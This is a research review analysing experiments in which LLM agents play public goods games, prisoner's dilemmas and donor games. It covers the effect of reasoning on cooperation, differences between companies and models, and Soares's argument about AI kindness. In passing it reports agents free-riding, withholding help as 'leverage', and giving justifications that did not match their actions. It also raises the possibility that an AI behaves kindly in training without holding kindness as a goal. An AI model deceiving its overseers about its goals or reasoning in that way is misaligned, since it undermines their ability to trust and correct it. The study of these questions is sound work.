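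The results show that agents in the sanction-free group also received the second-stage tokens. The o1-mini agents chose the sanctioning group in only 28% of cases and contributed 5.39 tokens on average, so their average payoff could not have exceeded 28.8 tokens if agents in the sanction-free group had received nothing in the second stage. Their actual average was 39.8 tokens. An o1-preview agent also noticed that agents in the sanction-free group who contributed nothing earned 40 tokens every round. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) describes the same arrangement in the human experiment.

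The published prompt leaves out the rules of the second stage, so it is less certain what the agents believed before the first round. An alternative prompt, which described the game as a community project, promised the extra tokens only to members of the sanctioning group. The share of agents who joined this group barely changed, from 99.6% to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 28.0% to 28.6% for o1-mini, so a mistaken belief about the tokens probably didn't drive the choice.

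This removes one objection to treating an agent's choice of group as a sign that it supports norms, but others remain. Each group shares its own pot, so a selfish agent has good reason to join the group with more contributors. The o3-mini agents with medium reasoning joined the sanctioning group every time but contributed only about half their tokens. GPT-4o Mini's agents chose the sanction-free group in 41% of cases, yet contributed at least 15 tokens in 83% of their decisions overall. The program also complicates the interpretation, because an agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes. One o1-preview agent calculated that it could earn 52 tokens this way. In the human experiment, a person alone in a group made no decision and earned 40.

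### The results beside the human data

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game five times with each model, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, which they ran only once because of cost. In the table below, a free-rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round. The first four models answer without a long chain of reasoning, and the others are reasoning models.

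| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% (last round) | not reported | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
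| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The models' contributions followed four patterns over the 15 rounds. The four models without long reasoning started at moderate levels and became more cooperative. The o1-mini agents contributed less and less and left the sanctioning group. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini stuck to a fixed amount, typically 10 tokens, whatever happened. Cooperation rose and fell with o1-preview and with o3-mini at high effort, but each played only one game, so it is unclear whether a second would have looked the same.

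The human average of 18.3 may cover only the sanctioning group. Lo Iacono and colleagues report that in the last round of the original experiment, 93% of people were in the sanctioning group and contributed 19.29 tokens, while the rest contributed 3.21, which makes about 18.1 overall. Gürerk reports that most people avoided the sanctioning group at first, so an average over all 30 rounds and both groups should be well below 18.1. If the 18.3 does cover only the sanctioning group, Llama's agents were more cooperative than the people over the game as a whole, since their 18.71 includes every round and both groups.

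A single experiment with 84 participants is also a narrow benchmark. Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, and in five of them the result met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of people chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in Valencia, members of that group contributed only 10.67 tokens. Across both groups, average contributions in the last round ranged from about 10 tokens in Oxford and Valencia to 19 in Zurich, and the average for the seven laboratories was 14.6.

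Against that range, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o seem to contribute about as much as typical Europeans, and o3-mini at medium and high settings contributed more than people did in the two least cooperative laboratories. Only o1-mini was far below every laboratory. The comparison is loose because the models' figures are averages over 15 rounds, while the human figures come from the thirtieth round. People also played in groups of twelve, where each token returns even less to its giver. Still, the human data don't support a simple contrast between cooperative people and selfish reasoning models.

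Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also write that the models without long reasoning consistently earned higher payoffs. Three reasoning models earned more than GPT-4o Mini, so "consistently" is too strong.

### How much the agents punished

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. They question whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer pleasant interactions.

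The ratio doesn't show how much the agents punished, but their payoffs give a rough estimate. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so it doesn't change the group's total. A contributed token adds 0.6 to the total, and a punishment token removes 4, one from the punisher and three from the target. The average payoff should therefore be 40, plus 0.6 times the average contribution, minus 4 times the average number of punishment tokens per agent. By this formula, Llama's agents would have earned 51.2 tokens per round without punishment. They earned 46.8, which implies about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. The same calculation gives almost none for GPT-4o, 1.9 for GPT-4o Mini and 2.6 for o3-mini at the high setting. GPT-4o earned the most, despite contributing five tokens fewer than Llama, because it punished so little.

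If Llama's agents also gave about 17 rewards for each punishment, they used almost their whole allowance to reward one another, and the rewards largely cancelled out. These are estimates, and Llama's payoffs varied so much between runs that one or two games may account for most of its punishment.

People in the original experiment had nearly stopped punishing by the end. In the last round, members of the sanctioning group earned 51.39 tokens, against 51.57 if nobody had punished, which amounts to one punishment token for every 22 people. Gürerk's explanation is that a credible threat made punishment unnecessary. By the same estimate, people in Oxford and Warsaw, the two laboratories where the result failed to replicate fully, were still using about 1.5 and 1.3 punishment tokens each in the last round.

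A preference for rewards is also hard to establish in games with nobody to punish. No agent using any of the four models without long reasoning ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, whereas some people in Gürerk's sanctioning group had to punish free-riders in the early rounds. One Llama agent wrote that it would reward full contributors and potentially punish the others, "if there were any". A better test would add a free-rider to a group of Llama agents and count how many of them pay to punish it.

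Punishment seems to have done harm among the o1-mini agents. One agent joined the sanctioning group in round 1, contributed 10 tokens and ended the round with a payoff of about -10.7 tokens. Even if it had spent its entire allowance on other members, it must have received at least eight punishment tokens. In round 2 it moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing, and it was still free-riding there in round 10. In Gürerk's account, harsh early punishment drove people towards cooperation because the cooperators who punished also kept contributing, and their group soon became the more profitable one. The o1-mini agents punished too, but they didn't make the sanctioning group worth returning to.

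The threat of punishment seems to have had little effect on Llama's contributions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the damage of a punishment token from 3 to 1, Llama still contributed 94% of its tokens. It contributed between 86% and 95% when they changed the multiplier, the price of punishment or the number of tokens each agent received. The o1-mini agents always contributed much less, between 7% and 50%. Their share was lowest with a multiplier of 2.5, even though contributing cost an agent least in that case. Each variation was run only once, so the differences between the o1-mini results may be mostly noise, but Llama's contributions stayed high in every variation.

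### The reasons the agents gave

The agents wrote a short justification for each decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these into 15 types, then compared the types across the four patterns. Agents that became more cooperative appealed to cooperation in 91.5% of their explanations for contributing, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. The o1-mini agents cited equilibrium reasoning in 35.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the cooperative agents, and openly mentioned free-riding in 28.3%, compared with 0.1%.

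The researchers conclude that reliable cooperation seems to depend less on general reasoning ability than on "specific pro-social cognitive orientations". But economic reasoning, usually about increasing payoffs, was nearly as common in the cooperative agents' explanations (86%) as in o1-mini's (92%). A Llama agent explained that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong within the round, because an agent that gives 20 tokens gets only about 4.6 back from them, although this agent also mentioned hoping for rewards. Some of Llama's generosity may therefore come from a mistake about its own payoff, which the classification would count as a cooperative argument.

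The agents' explanations also do not show what caused their decisions. An agent about to contribute nothing can hardly justify that as helping the group, so there would be some link between explanations and actions even if the stated reasons had no effect. One o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

The standard prompt asked agents to explain their reasoning before giving their contribution. The community project prompt asked for the contribution first, so the written explanation could not influence it. Llama contributed 18.71 on average under the standard prompt and 18.79 under the community project prompt. This suggests that Llama did not need to write out a cooperative reason in order to cooperate, although the second figure comes from one run and the story in the prompt also changed. The order matters less for the reasoning models, since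 they work through the problem before writing any answer.

An agent's justifications could influence its later decisions in another way, because the program included them in its next prompts. That may be why the o3-mini agents at the medium setting repeated almost the same argument for 15 rounds. Researchers could test this by changing the stored justifications but not the stored actions, and checking whether contributions change.

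The classification has weaknesses. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite earlier work, including the GovSim study, for high agreement between models and human readers, but the researcher who checked GovSim's detailed labels agreed with 72% of them. Some of the reported percentages also can't be separate measurements. Exactly 75.0% of explanations for sanctioning decisions appealed to cooperation in each of the three less cooperative patterns, with no margin of error given. The large differences for o1-mini's contributions are more reliable because they have margins of error.

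### Later experiments with sanctions

How much a group needs sanctions depends on how much its members contribute without them. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) placed agents running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in groups of four for ten rounds. Each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. In the human experiment that Teo copied, people contributed more when they could punish one another. Without punishment, people start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less and less, but the Qwen agents' contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds at every model size.

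*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested sanctions in the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish at the others' expense. The agents moved towards cooperation when the costs of punishment were explicit and increasing, though the researchers call the study preliminary. The result resembles that of the donor game with punishment, where a stated threat may have mattered more to Claude's agents than the few punishments they used.

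Reputation is one possible solution to the second-order problem, because people who punish free-riders may gain a better reputation. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested third-party punishment, in which simulated agents could punish offences that had not harmed them. The agents punished less when punishment was anonymous but still did so in a substantial share of cases. This suggests that concern for reputation accounts for some of the punishment and moral motives for some of the rest, though the agents may also have been reproducing accounts of such experiments in their training data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents always punished anonymously, so their game lacked a reputational incentive that could have helped sustain the sanctions. The validation study also found that open discussion before each round of a public goods game raised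 contributions further.

Punishment can also spread by imitation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvest a shared resource without being told exactly how their actions affect their rewards. They can punish one another individually, copy the strategies and beliefs of peers who earn more, and propose and vote on a group norm. Copying should undermine punishment at first, because contributors who don't punish earn more than those who do and so attract more imitators. But this difference in earnings shrinks as free-riders become rare. The paper reports that punishment and imitation together can produce cooperation with several underlying models.

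Other researchers have taken punishment out of the hands of ordinary members. One condition of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests whether traders will pay to punish cheaters or leave the cost to others. In another, a program monitors the market and escalates penalties, so no trader personally pays for punishment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections to the public goods game and lets experimenters vary how visible punishment is.

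In another of Gürerk's experiments, human team leaders chose between rewarding and punishing their teams. Almost all of them began with rewards, and their teams did better for a while. Most leaders eventually switched to punishment, and by the end cooperation had broken down completely in the teams that still relied on rewards. The Llama agents behaved like the leaders at the start of that experiment, and they had no reason to change because none of them free-rode in 15 rounds.

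## Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

OpenAI's o1-mini contributed far less in the public goods game than the models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but the models they compared came from several companies and differed in many ways besides reasoning. The strongest evidence for the claim comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which paired each reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly.

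### Cooperation with and without reasoning

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a public goods game once. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a pot that doubles. Each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. The prompt describes everything else, including the preferable strategy, as uncertain, and doesn't tell the model to earn as many points as it can.

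GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six reasoning steps before answering, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. In one trial, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal that the prompt had not mentioned. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%.

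The second experiment compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. In the dictator game, a player divides 100 points with a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives 200.

| Model | Share given, dictator game | Cooperates, prisoner's dilemma | Contributes, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
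| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 4 points for Claude and 93 for Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in that game even without reasoning, and it cooperated less than o1 did with reasoning.

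Most of the pairs also differ in training. OpenAI trained o1 further to reason, so its selfishness could come from that training rather than from the reasoning it does during a game. Li and Shirado assume that the models in a pair share the same foundations because their release dates are close. Two of their comparisons avoid this problem by using the same weights: GPT-4o with and without written reasoning steps, and Claude with and without extended thinking. In the public goods game, cooperation fell with reasoning by 63 points for GPT-4o and 6 points for Claude.

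### Punishment and mixed groups

Three more games tested whether the models would give up points to punish others. In the ultimatum game, the model names the smallest share of 100 points it would accept from a partner, knowing that a refusal leaves both with nothing. A higher minimum means more willingness to punish a low offer. In the second game, the model can spend 6 points to take 30 from a partner who gave nothing in return for its gift. In the third, it can do the same to a stranger who took points from another stranger.

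o1 punished the partner in 4% of trials and the thieving stranger in 59%, compared with 13% and 98% for GPT-4o. The reasoning version of Gemini also punished less than its counterpart, but DeepSeek and Claude showed a mixed pattern. DeepSeek-R1 demanded about 22 points in the ultimatum game, against 10 for V3, and punished the thief every time. A purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero and never pay to punish. R1 therefore refused to cooperate without being consistently selfish.

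Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 groups for each possible mix. Groups of only GPT-4o agents contributed almost all the time, and groups of only o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time throughout. In mixed groups, GPT-4o gradually contributed less and o1 gradually contributed more. Groups with two of each started at about 57% and ended below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

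The all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the all-o1 groups 740. These figures seem to count only the gain from contributing. Four players who keep everything for ten rounds have 4,000 points between them, and each contribution adds 100 to that total, so full cooperation would add another 4,000. By this reading, the GPT-4o groups captured 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 18.5%, which matches how often they contributed. With the 4,000 points that players could have kept anyway, the GPT-4o groups earned 1.7 times as much as the o1 groups, not five times.

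### The human finding behind the title

Li and Shirado's title comes from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. They found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate, and concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection can suppress the impulse. Li and Shirado call this interpretation debated, and one paper they cite, from 2016, reports that extreme time pressure makes people more selfish.

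The parallel with people is suggestive, but o1 and GPT-4o differ in training as well as in how long they think, whereas hurried and unhurried people differ only in how long they think. Li and Shirado tentatively suggest that models might resemble people here because post-training with human feedback rewards cooperative answers, which would make quick answers generous. They also suggest that reasoning techniques descend partly from programs built to beat professionals at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments do not test the link to poker.

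### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the selfish best reply, meaning the choice that earns the player most given what the others do. If so, a reasoning model should choose whichever of defection and cooperation earns it more, and respond more than other models to changes in the rules.

Alternatively, reasoning models may cooperate less because of the problems they are trained on. Developers train them largely with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A model trained this way may treat a game as another such problem and give the textbook solution. If so, it should sometimes defect even when defecting earns it less, and switching reasoning off should not fully restore cooperation, because the habit is in the weights.

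The choice of games may also explain why reasoning models seem less cooperative. In theory, the best choice is to defect in a game played once or for a known number of rounds, so careful reasoners will look selfish in experiments with such games. If so, the difference between reasoning models and others should shrink or reverse in games with no known end or where reputations matter. This is compatible with the best-reply explanation, since a model that looks for best replies will look selfish in exactly the games where defection is the best choice.

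The results for the o1 groups suggest that the choice of games is only part of the explanation. After the first round, players read in the prompt that they would play again with the same group, and no last round was ever mentioned. If the others would stop contributing for good after one defection, a selfish player can get 200 points in every round by contributing, or 250 now and 100 in each later round by defecting. That player should contribute if the next round counts at least a third as much as this one. The o1 agents could therefore have sustained cooperation for selfish reasons, but they didn't. However, universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the agents had no way to agree on a better one.

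### Reasoning where reputation pays

Zhu and colleagues argue, in reply to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives rather than inherently less cooperative. In their gossip experiments, the reasoning models cooperated when gossip made a good reputation valuable, and almost never in games with a known end or without gossip. GPT-4o Mini, a chat model, cooperated in most games with gossip, whether or not cooperating raised its payoff.

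Their best comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they ran both with and without reasoning. In the version where both partners choose at once, with gossip and no stated end, it cooperated 68% of the time without reasoning and 100% with it. Without gossip, it never cooperated in either mode. Reasoning raised its cooperation only where cooperating was to its advantage, as the best-reply explanation predicts.

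The wider contrast between chat and reasoning models is less clear. Zhu and colleagues class Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B as reasoning models but list them as "Instruct" versions, a label usually given to models that answer without long reasoning. DeepSeek's chat mode also defected whenever that was the theoretically recommended move, so excessive cooperation is a trait of particular chat models, above all GPT-4o Mini.

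The prompt also limits the reply, because it told agents to pursue only their own payoff and explained how to check for an equilibrium. The results therefore show that strong reasoners follow selfish instructions more competently, but they don't explain why o1 behaved selfishly in Li and Shirado's games, where the prompt gave agents no goal.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) suggests that models may withhold help for reasons other than playing a best reply. Its agents worked together on tasks in which they could help each other at no loss to themselves, yet some models still did not. The researchers examined 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting, and concluded that the models that failed to cooperate had usually chosen not to, though they caution that such notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. In its notes, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used terms such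 as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times. An agent that expects to trade favours might gain by holding out, but o3 seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation. Some failures had a different cause, as GPT-4.1 Mini seldom withheld help but performed badly because it lacked skill.

### What reinforcement learning does

A direct test of the training explanation would take one model, train a copy of it on mathematics, and have both play the same social dilemmas. None of these experiments does that, and neither does *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026). "Greedy" in that title is a technical term for a player that keeps choosing whatever has given the highest reward so far instead of trying alternatives that might do better.

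Reinforcement learning on language models' own written reasoning made them explore more and act better on what they knew in tic-tac-toe and in bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A bandit problem has no other player to help or exploit, so performance on it doesn't measure generosity. The result suggests that such training makes a model better at pursuing a score. If a model pursues its own points in a social dilemma, the same skill could make it defect more reliably.

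DeepSeek's models come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because the company built R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model that underlies V3. R1 cooperated less than V3 in Li and Shirado's one-shot games, but more than V3 in Felipe Affonso's comparison of 25 models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, where the games usually lasted ten rounds. The training's effect on cooperation seems to depend on the game.

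### Thinking switched on and off

Affonso averaged each model's cooperation over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. The models played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and 16 of them also played against one another. Three comparisons show the effect of thinking.

| Model | Cooperation, standard | Cooperation, thinking |
|---|---|---|
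| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 31.0% | 36.6% |

These differences are much smaller than those in Li and Shirado's table. One reason may be that the standard models also wrote visible text while deciding in most rounds. GPT-4o lost most of its cooperation after only five or six written steps, so a standard model that explains its decision may already have reasoned enough to become less cooperative.

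Models can also cooperate unreliably when they answer without reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played four social dilemmas with different numbers of past rounds in the prompt. Without explicit reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated practically every time in one game. In another, it cooperated 100% of the time with no history, less than 1% with one or two past rounds, 99% with three and never with five. With 80 past rounds, it averaged 67% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 points, consistent with two runs near 100% and one near zero.

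### Differences between companies and generations

In Affonso's data, cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and these differences between models are far larger than any effect of thinking. By comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis Affonso cites.

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over time. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for 2.5 and 57% for 3. Affonso labels only three of the 25 models as thinking models, but GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and the Gemini 3 models also reason by default. The move to default reasoning thus coincided with a large drop in cooperation at OpenAI and a large increase at Google.

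Larger models don't follow these trends consistently. GPT-5.4 cooperated more than GPT-5.3 (48% of the time versus 23%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro (36% versus 56%). The nine most advanced models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so their figures are less precise, but these two gaps are too large to be just noise.

Four advanced Claude models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the cheaper Haiku 4.5. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But the comparison is uneven because the advanced models never played against other language models, many of which defect. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku's only 50%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1% after a partner defected. If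 Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of 37%, counting only rounds after the first. Nearly half of the gap between the two models may therefore come from differences in their partners' behavior, although a model also influences how its partners behave.

The behavior of GPT-5 Nano's opponents can't explain its result, because it cooperated after only 2.1% of their cooperative moves. That is poor play even for a selfish agent. Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Willis and colleagues' game (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector). Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 points, constant cooperation earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds then defecting in the last earns 32, the maximum.

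Gemini 3 Pro played much more like that best reply. It cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1, which doesn't produce a long chain of reasoning, fell from 47% to 1.5% over the same two rounds, so a model can exploit a known ending without long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in both rounds, whereas people cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of such games. Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake but acknowledges that Claude may not be applying backward reasoning.

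### Which explanation fits best

The evidence best fits the idea that reasoning makes a model better at pursuing a goal, while the prompt or the model's training supplies the goal. When Zhu and colleagues told agents to be selfish, the best-reply explanation accounted for DeepSeek's behaviour in both kinds of game. That explanation also fits Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round. The choice of games explains much of the large drop in cooperation in Li and Shirado's table, since most of their games were played once and defection was the profitable move.

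Playing the best reply doesn't explain R1's costly punishment, o3's reluctance to give free help or GPT-5 Nano's losing strategy. The idea that training on checkable problems leads models to treat games as puzzles fits GPT-5 Nano best, because constant defection is the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma of known length. This idea remains a plausible guess until someone isolates the effect of that training. Companies also train their models to be helpful or fair in different ways, which could produce the same differences.

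Nearly all current models can reason, so the label "reasoning model" is of little use in predicting how cooperative one will be. Thinking barely changed cooperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and successive versions from one company differed by 20 points or more. The newest models Affonso tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. He tested the advanced Claude models only with extended thinking off, and their high cooperation might drop with it on. A useful next experiment would run one model at several reasoning settings, with and without a stated goal, in both one-shot games and games with no fixed end.

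## Whether the cooperation is inherited or emergent

If reasoning mainly makes a model better at pursuing a goal, its inclination to cooperate must come from its training, the prompt or the play itself. The source matters to a dispute about whether AI systems could be kind. In *Niceness Is Unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, argues that human kindness came from particular evolutionary pressures acting on a particular kind of brain. He doesn't expect AI training to reproduce it.

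### The argument from evolution and the reply from text

Soares argues against the hope that AI systems will come to care about others if training rewards them for getting along. He acknowledges that sociopaths have not taken over the human population and that people can often detect those who only pretend to care, so sincere concern seems to be advantageous. This is close to the reasoning behind indirect reciprocity, in which the benefits of a good reputation outweigh the effort of earning it.

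Soares replies that caring is only one way to win allies. Kinder ancestors presumably had more children because they formed alliances more easily, but an agent could also form them by having a record of honesty or by making its thinking easy for others to inspect. Many details of human kindness could also have turned out differently, such as how long our patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke us. A mind that differed in those details might not seem kind at all.

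Human empathy may come from reusing the brain machinery with which people model themselves to model others, so that imagining someone else's pain hurts. An AI with a different design might lack this overlap. Soares also expects that an AI that examines its own conflicting motives would be liable to discard any kindness it has. He imagines one that thinks kindly about particular people but recommends ruthless moves when it reasons about game theory, and then decides to trust the game-theoretic reasoning.

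The reply is that a language model doesn't have to evolve kindness, because it learns from people who already have it. Its training text is full of people praising generosity, resenting free-riders and forgiving mistakes. One reader who commented on Soares's essay argued by analogy that aliens who had never met us would be unlikely to think of the shape of a human body, but would soon have a concept of it if they dealt with human civilisation. Another reader pointed out that developers needn't rerun evolution to copy what it produced. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI will plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. *What Are the Best Arguments For/Against AIs Being Slightly Nice*, a forum post that summarises his exchange with Soares, treats the question as unresolved.

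The analogy explains how a model could come to know human norms, but a model could know a norm without following it, or follow it without caring about the people it protects. Soares expects that an AI might behave kindly in training without making kindness one of its goals.

His argument also limits what the experiments can prove. He lists a reputation for honesty among the substitutes for kindness, so he can readily accept that selfish agents might cooperate by tracking reputations. Emergent cooperation is therefore weaker evidence against him than it may seem. Inherited cooperation bears more directly on the reply, because it would show that human norms can pass from text into behaviour.

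A commenter on *The Curious Case of Pretty Good Human Inner/Outer Alignment*, drawing on the work of Brian Skyrms, traces human niceness to two conditions. Genes spread locally, so our ancestors mostly dealt with individuals whose strategies resembled their own, and they met the same individuals repeatedly. The commenter doubts that these conditions would hold between a powerful AI and us. They do hold among the agents in most of the experiments, since every agent in a group is a copy of one model, so cooperation among these agents is weak evidence of how they would treat people.

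### Did selection make Claude's agents more generous?

Claude's agents gave more on average as the ten generations of the donor game went by. That looks like cooperation emerging through selection, but Vallinder and Hughes raise another possibility: Claude's newcomers may tend to write more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they read. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for use in evolutionary biology, separates the two effects:

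Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is an agent's donation rate, and *w* is the number of successors it has in the next generation. Δ*z* is the average donation rate of an agent's successors minus its own, and a bar marks a population average. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if more generous agents leave more successors. The other term measures biased transmission and is positive if successors give more, on average, than the agents they descend from.

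The equation simplifies in the donor game. Six of the 12 agents survive, and six newcomers read advice from all six survivors. Each survivor therefore accounts for two places in the new population, its own and, on average, one newcomer's, while eliminated agents account for none. With these weights, selection equals the survivors' average minus the old population's average, and transmission equals the new population's average minus the survivors'.

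Suppose a hypothetical population gives 50% on average, the agents who survive had given 52%, and the newcomers give 56%. If the survivors keep giving 52% and make up half of the new population, the new average is 54%. Selection contributed 2 points of the gain (52 − 50) and transmission the other 2 (54 − 52). Two more hypothetical populations show that the same rise can have different causes.

| Invented population | Old average | Survivors | Newcomers | New average | Due to selection | Due to transmission |
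|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects | 50% | 52% | 56% | 54% | +2 | +2 |
| Selection only | 50% | 54% | 54% | 54% | +4 | 0 |
| Rewriting only | 50% | 50% | 58% | 54% | 0 | +4 |

A graph of average giving would look identical in all three cases.

For each model's best run, Vallinder and Hughes plot every agent's average donation in every generation, along with the difference between survivors and eliminated agents. Half of that difference is the selection term, because half the population survives. In the example with both effects, survivors gave 52% and eliminated agents gave 48%, so the selection term is 2 points. The selection effect in Claude's best run looked weak, so transmission may account for much of the rise. But one run per model, picked because it ended richest, is a poor basis for an estimate. A better estimate would require every agent's donation rate in all five runs.

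Even then the split would be hard to interpret, because an agent's donation rate depends on the agents it plays with. Under Claude's printed strategy from generation 10, an agent gives 62% in the first round and climbs to 89% if the others do the same. A survivor can therefore give more in its next generation because the newcomers are generous, and this increase appears as transmission in the equation even though the survivor's strategy hasn't changed. Vallinder and Hughes propose a remedy, comparing new agents' strategies in the presence of a fixed background population. A researcher could test each survivor's and each newcomer's strategy against the same 11 partners.

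The scores cause a further complication, because newcomers see the survivors' final scores beside their advice. If the top scorer happens to be generous, a newcomer that copies it has learned from payoffs, but the equation counts this as transmission too. To separate this learning from the model's own leanings, a researcher could show some newcomers the advice without the scores, or with the scores shuffled. If Claude's newcomers still raised the amounts, the generosity would come from training, and the trend over ten generations would be an inherited tendency that reappears at every rewriting. If they no longer raised the amounts, they had been learning from what worked. Each newcomer's strategy takes one prompt, so a test with hundreds of them would take little compute.

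### Where the differences between models begin

Differences between models in the first generation suggest inheritance, since those agents have no advice to copy. Claude's printed first-generation strategy starts by giving 40%, and GPT-4o's starts by giving 20%. But Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude was not much more generous than Gemini at the start, although Claude's populations ended far richer. An inherited difference in initial generosity might explain why Claude outdid GPT-4o, but it can't be the main reason Claude outdid Gemini.

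In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered their partners 40% to 50% of the money, near the human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The models played much alike in competitive games. Affonso attributes the shared competitive skill to the logical content of the text that all models learn from, and the differences in cooperation to each company's training pipeline.

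Inherited cooperation should also persist when a change of rules makes it pointless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game first used to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, contributions are not refunded, and a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with probability *p*.

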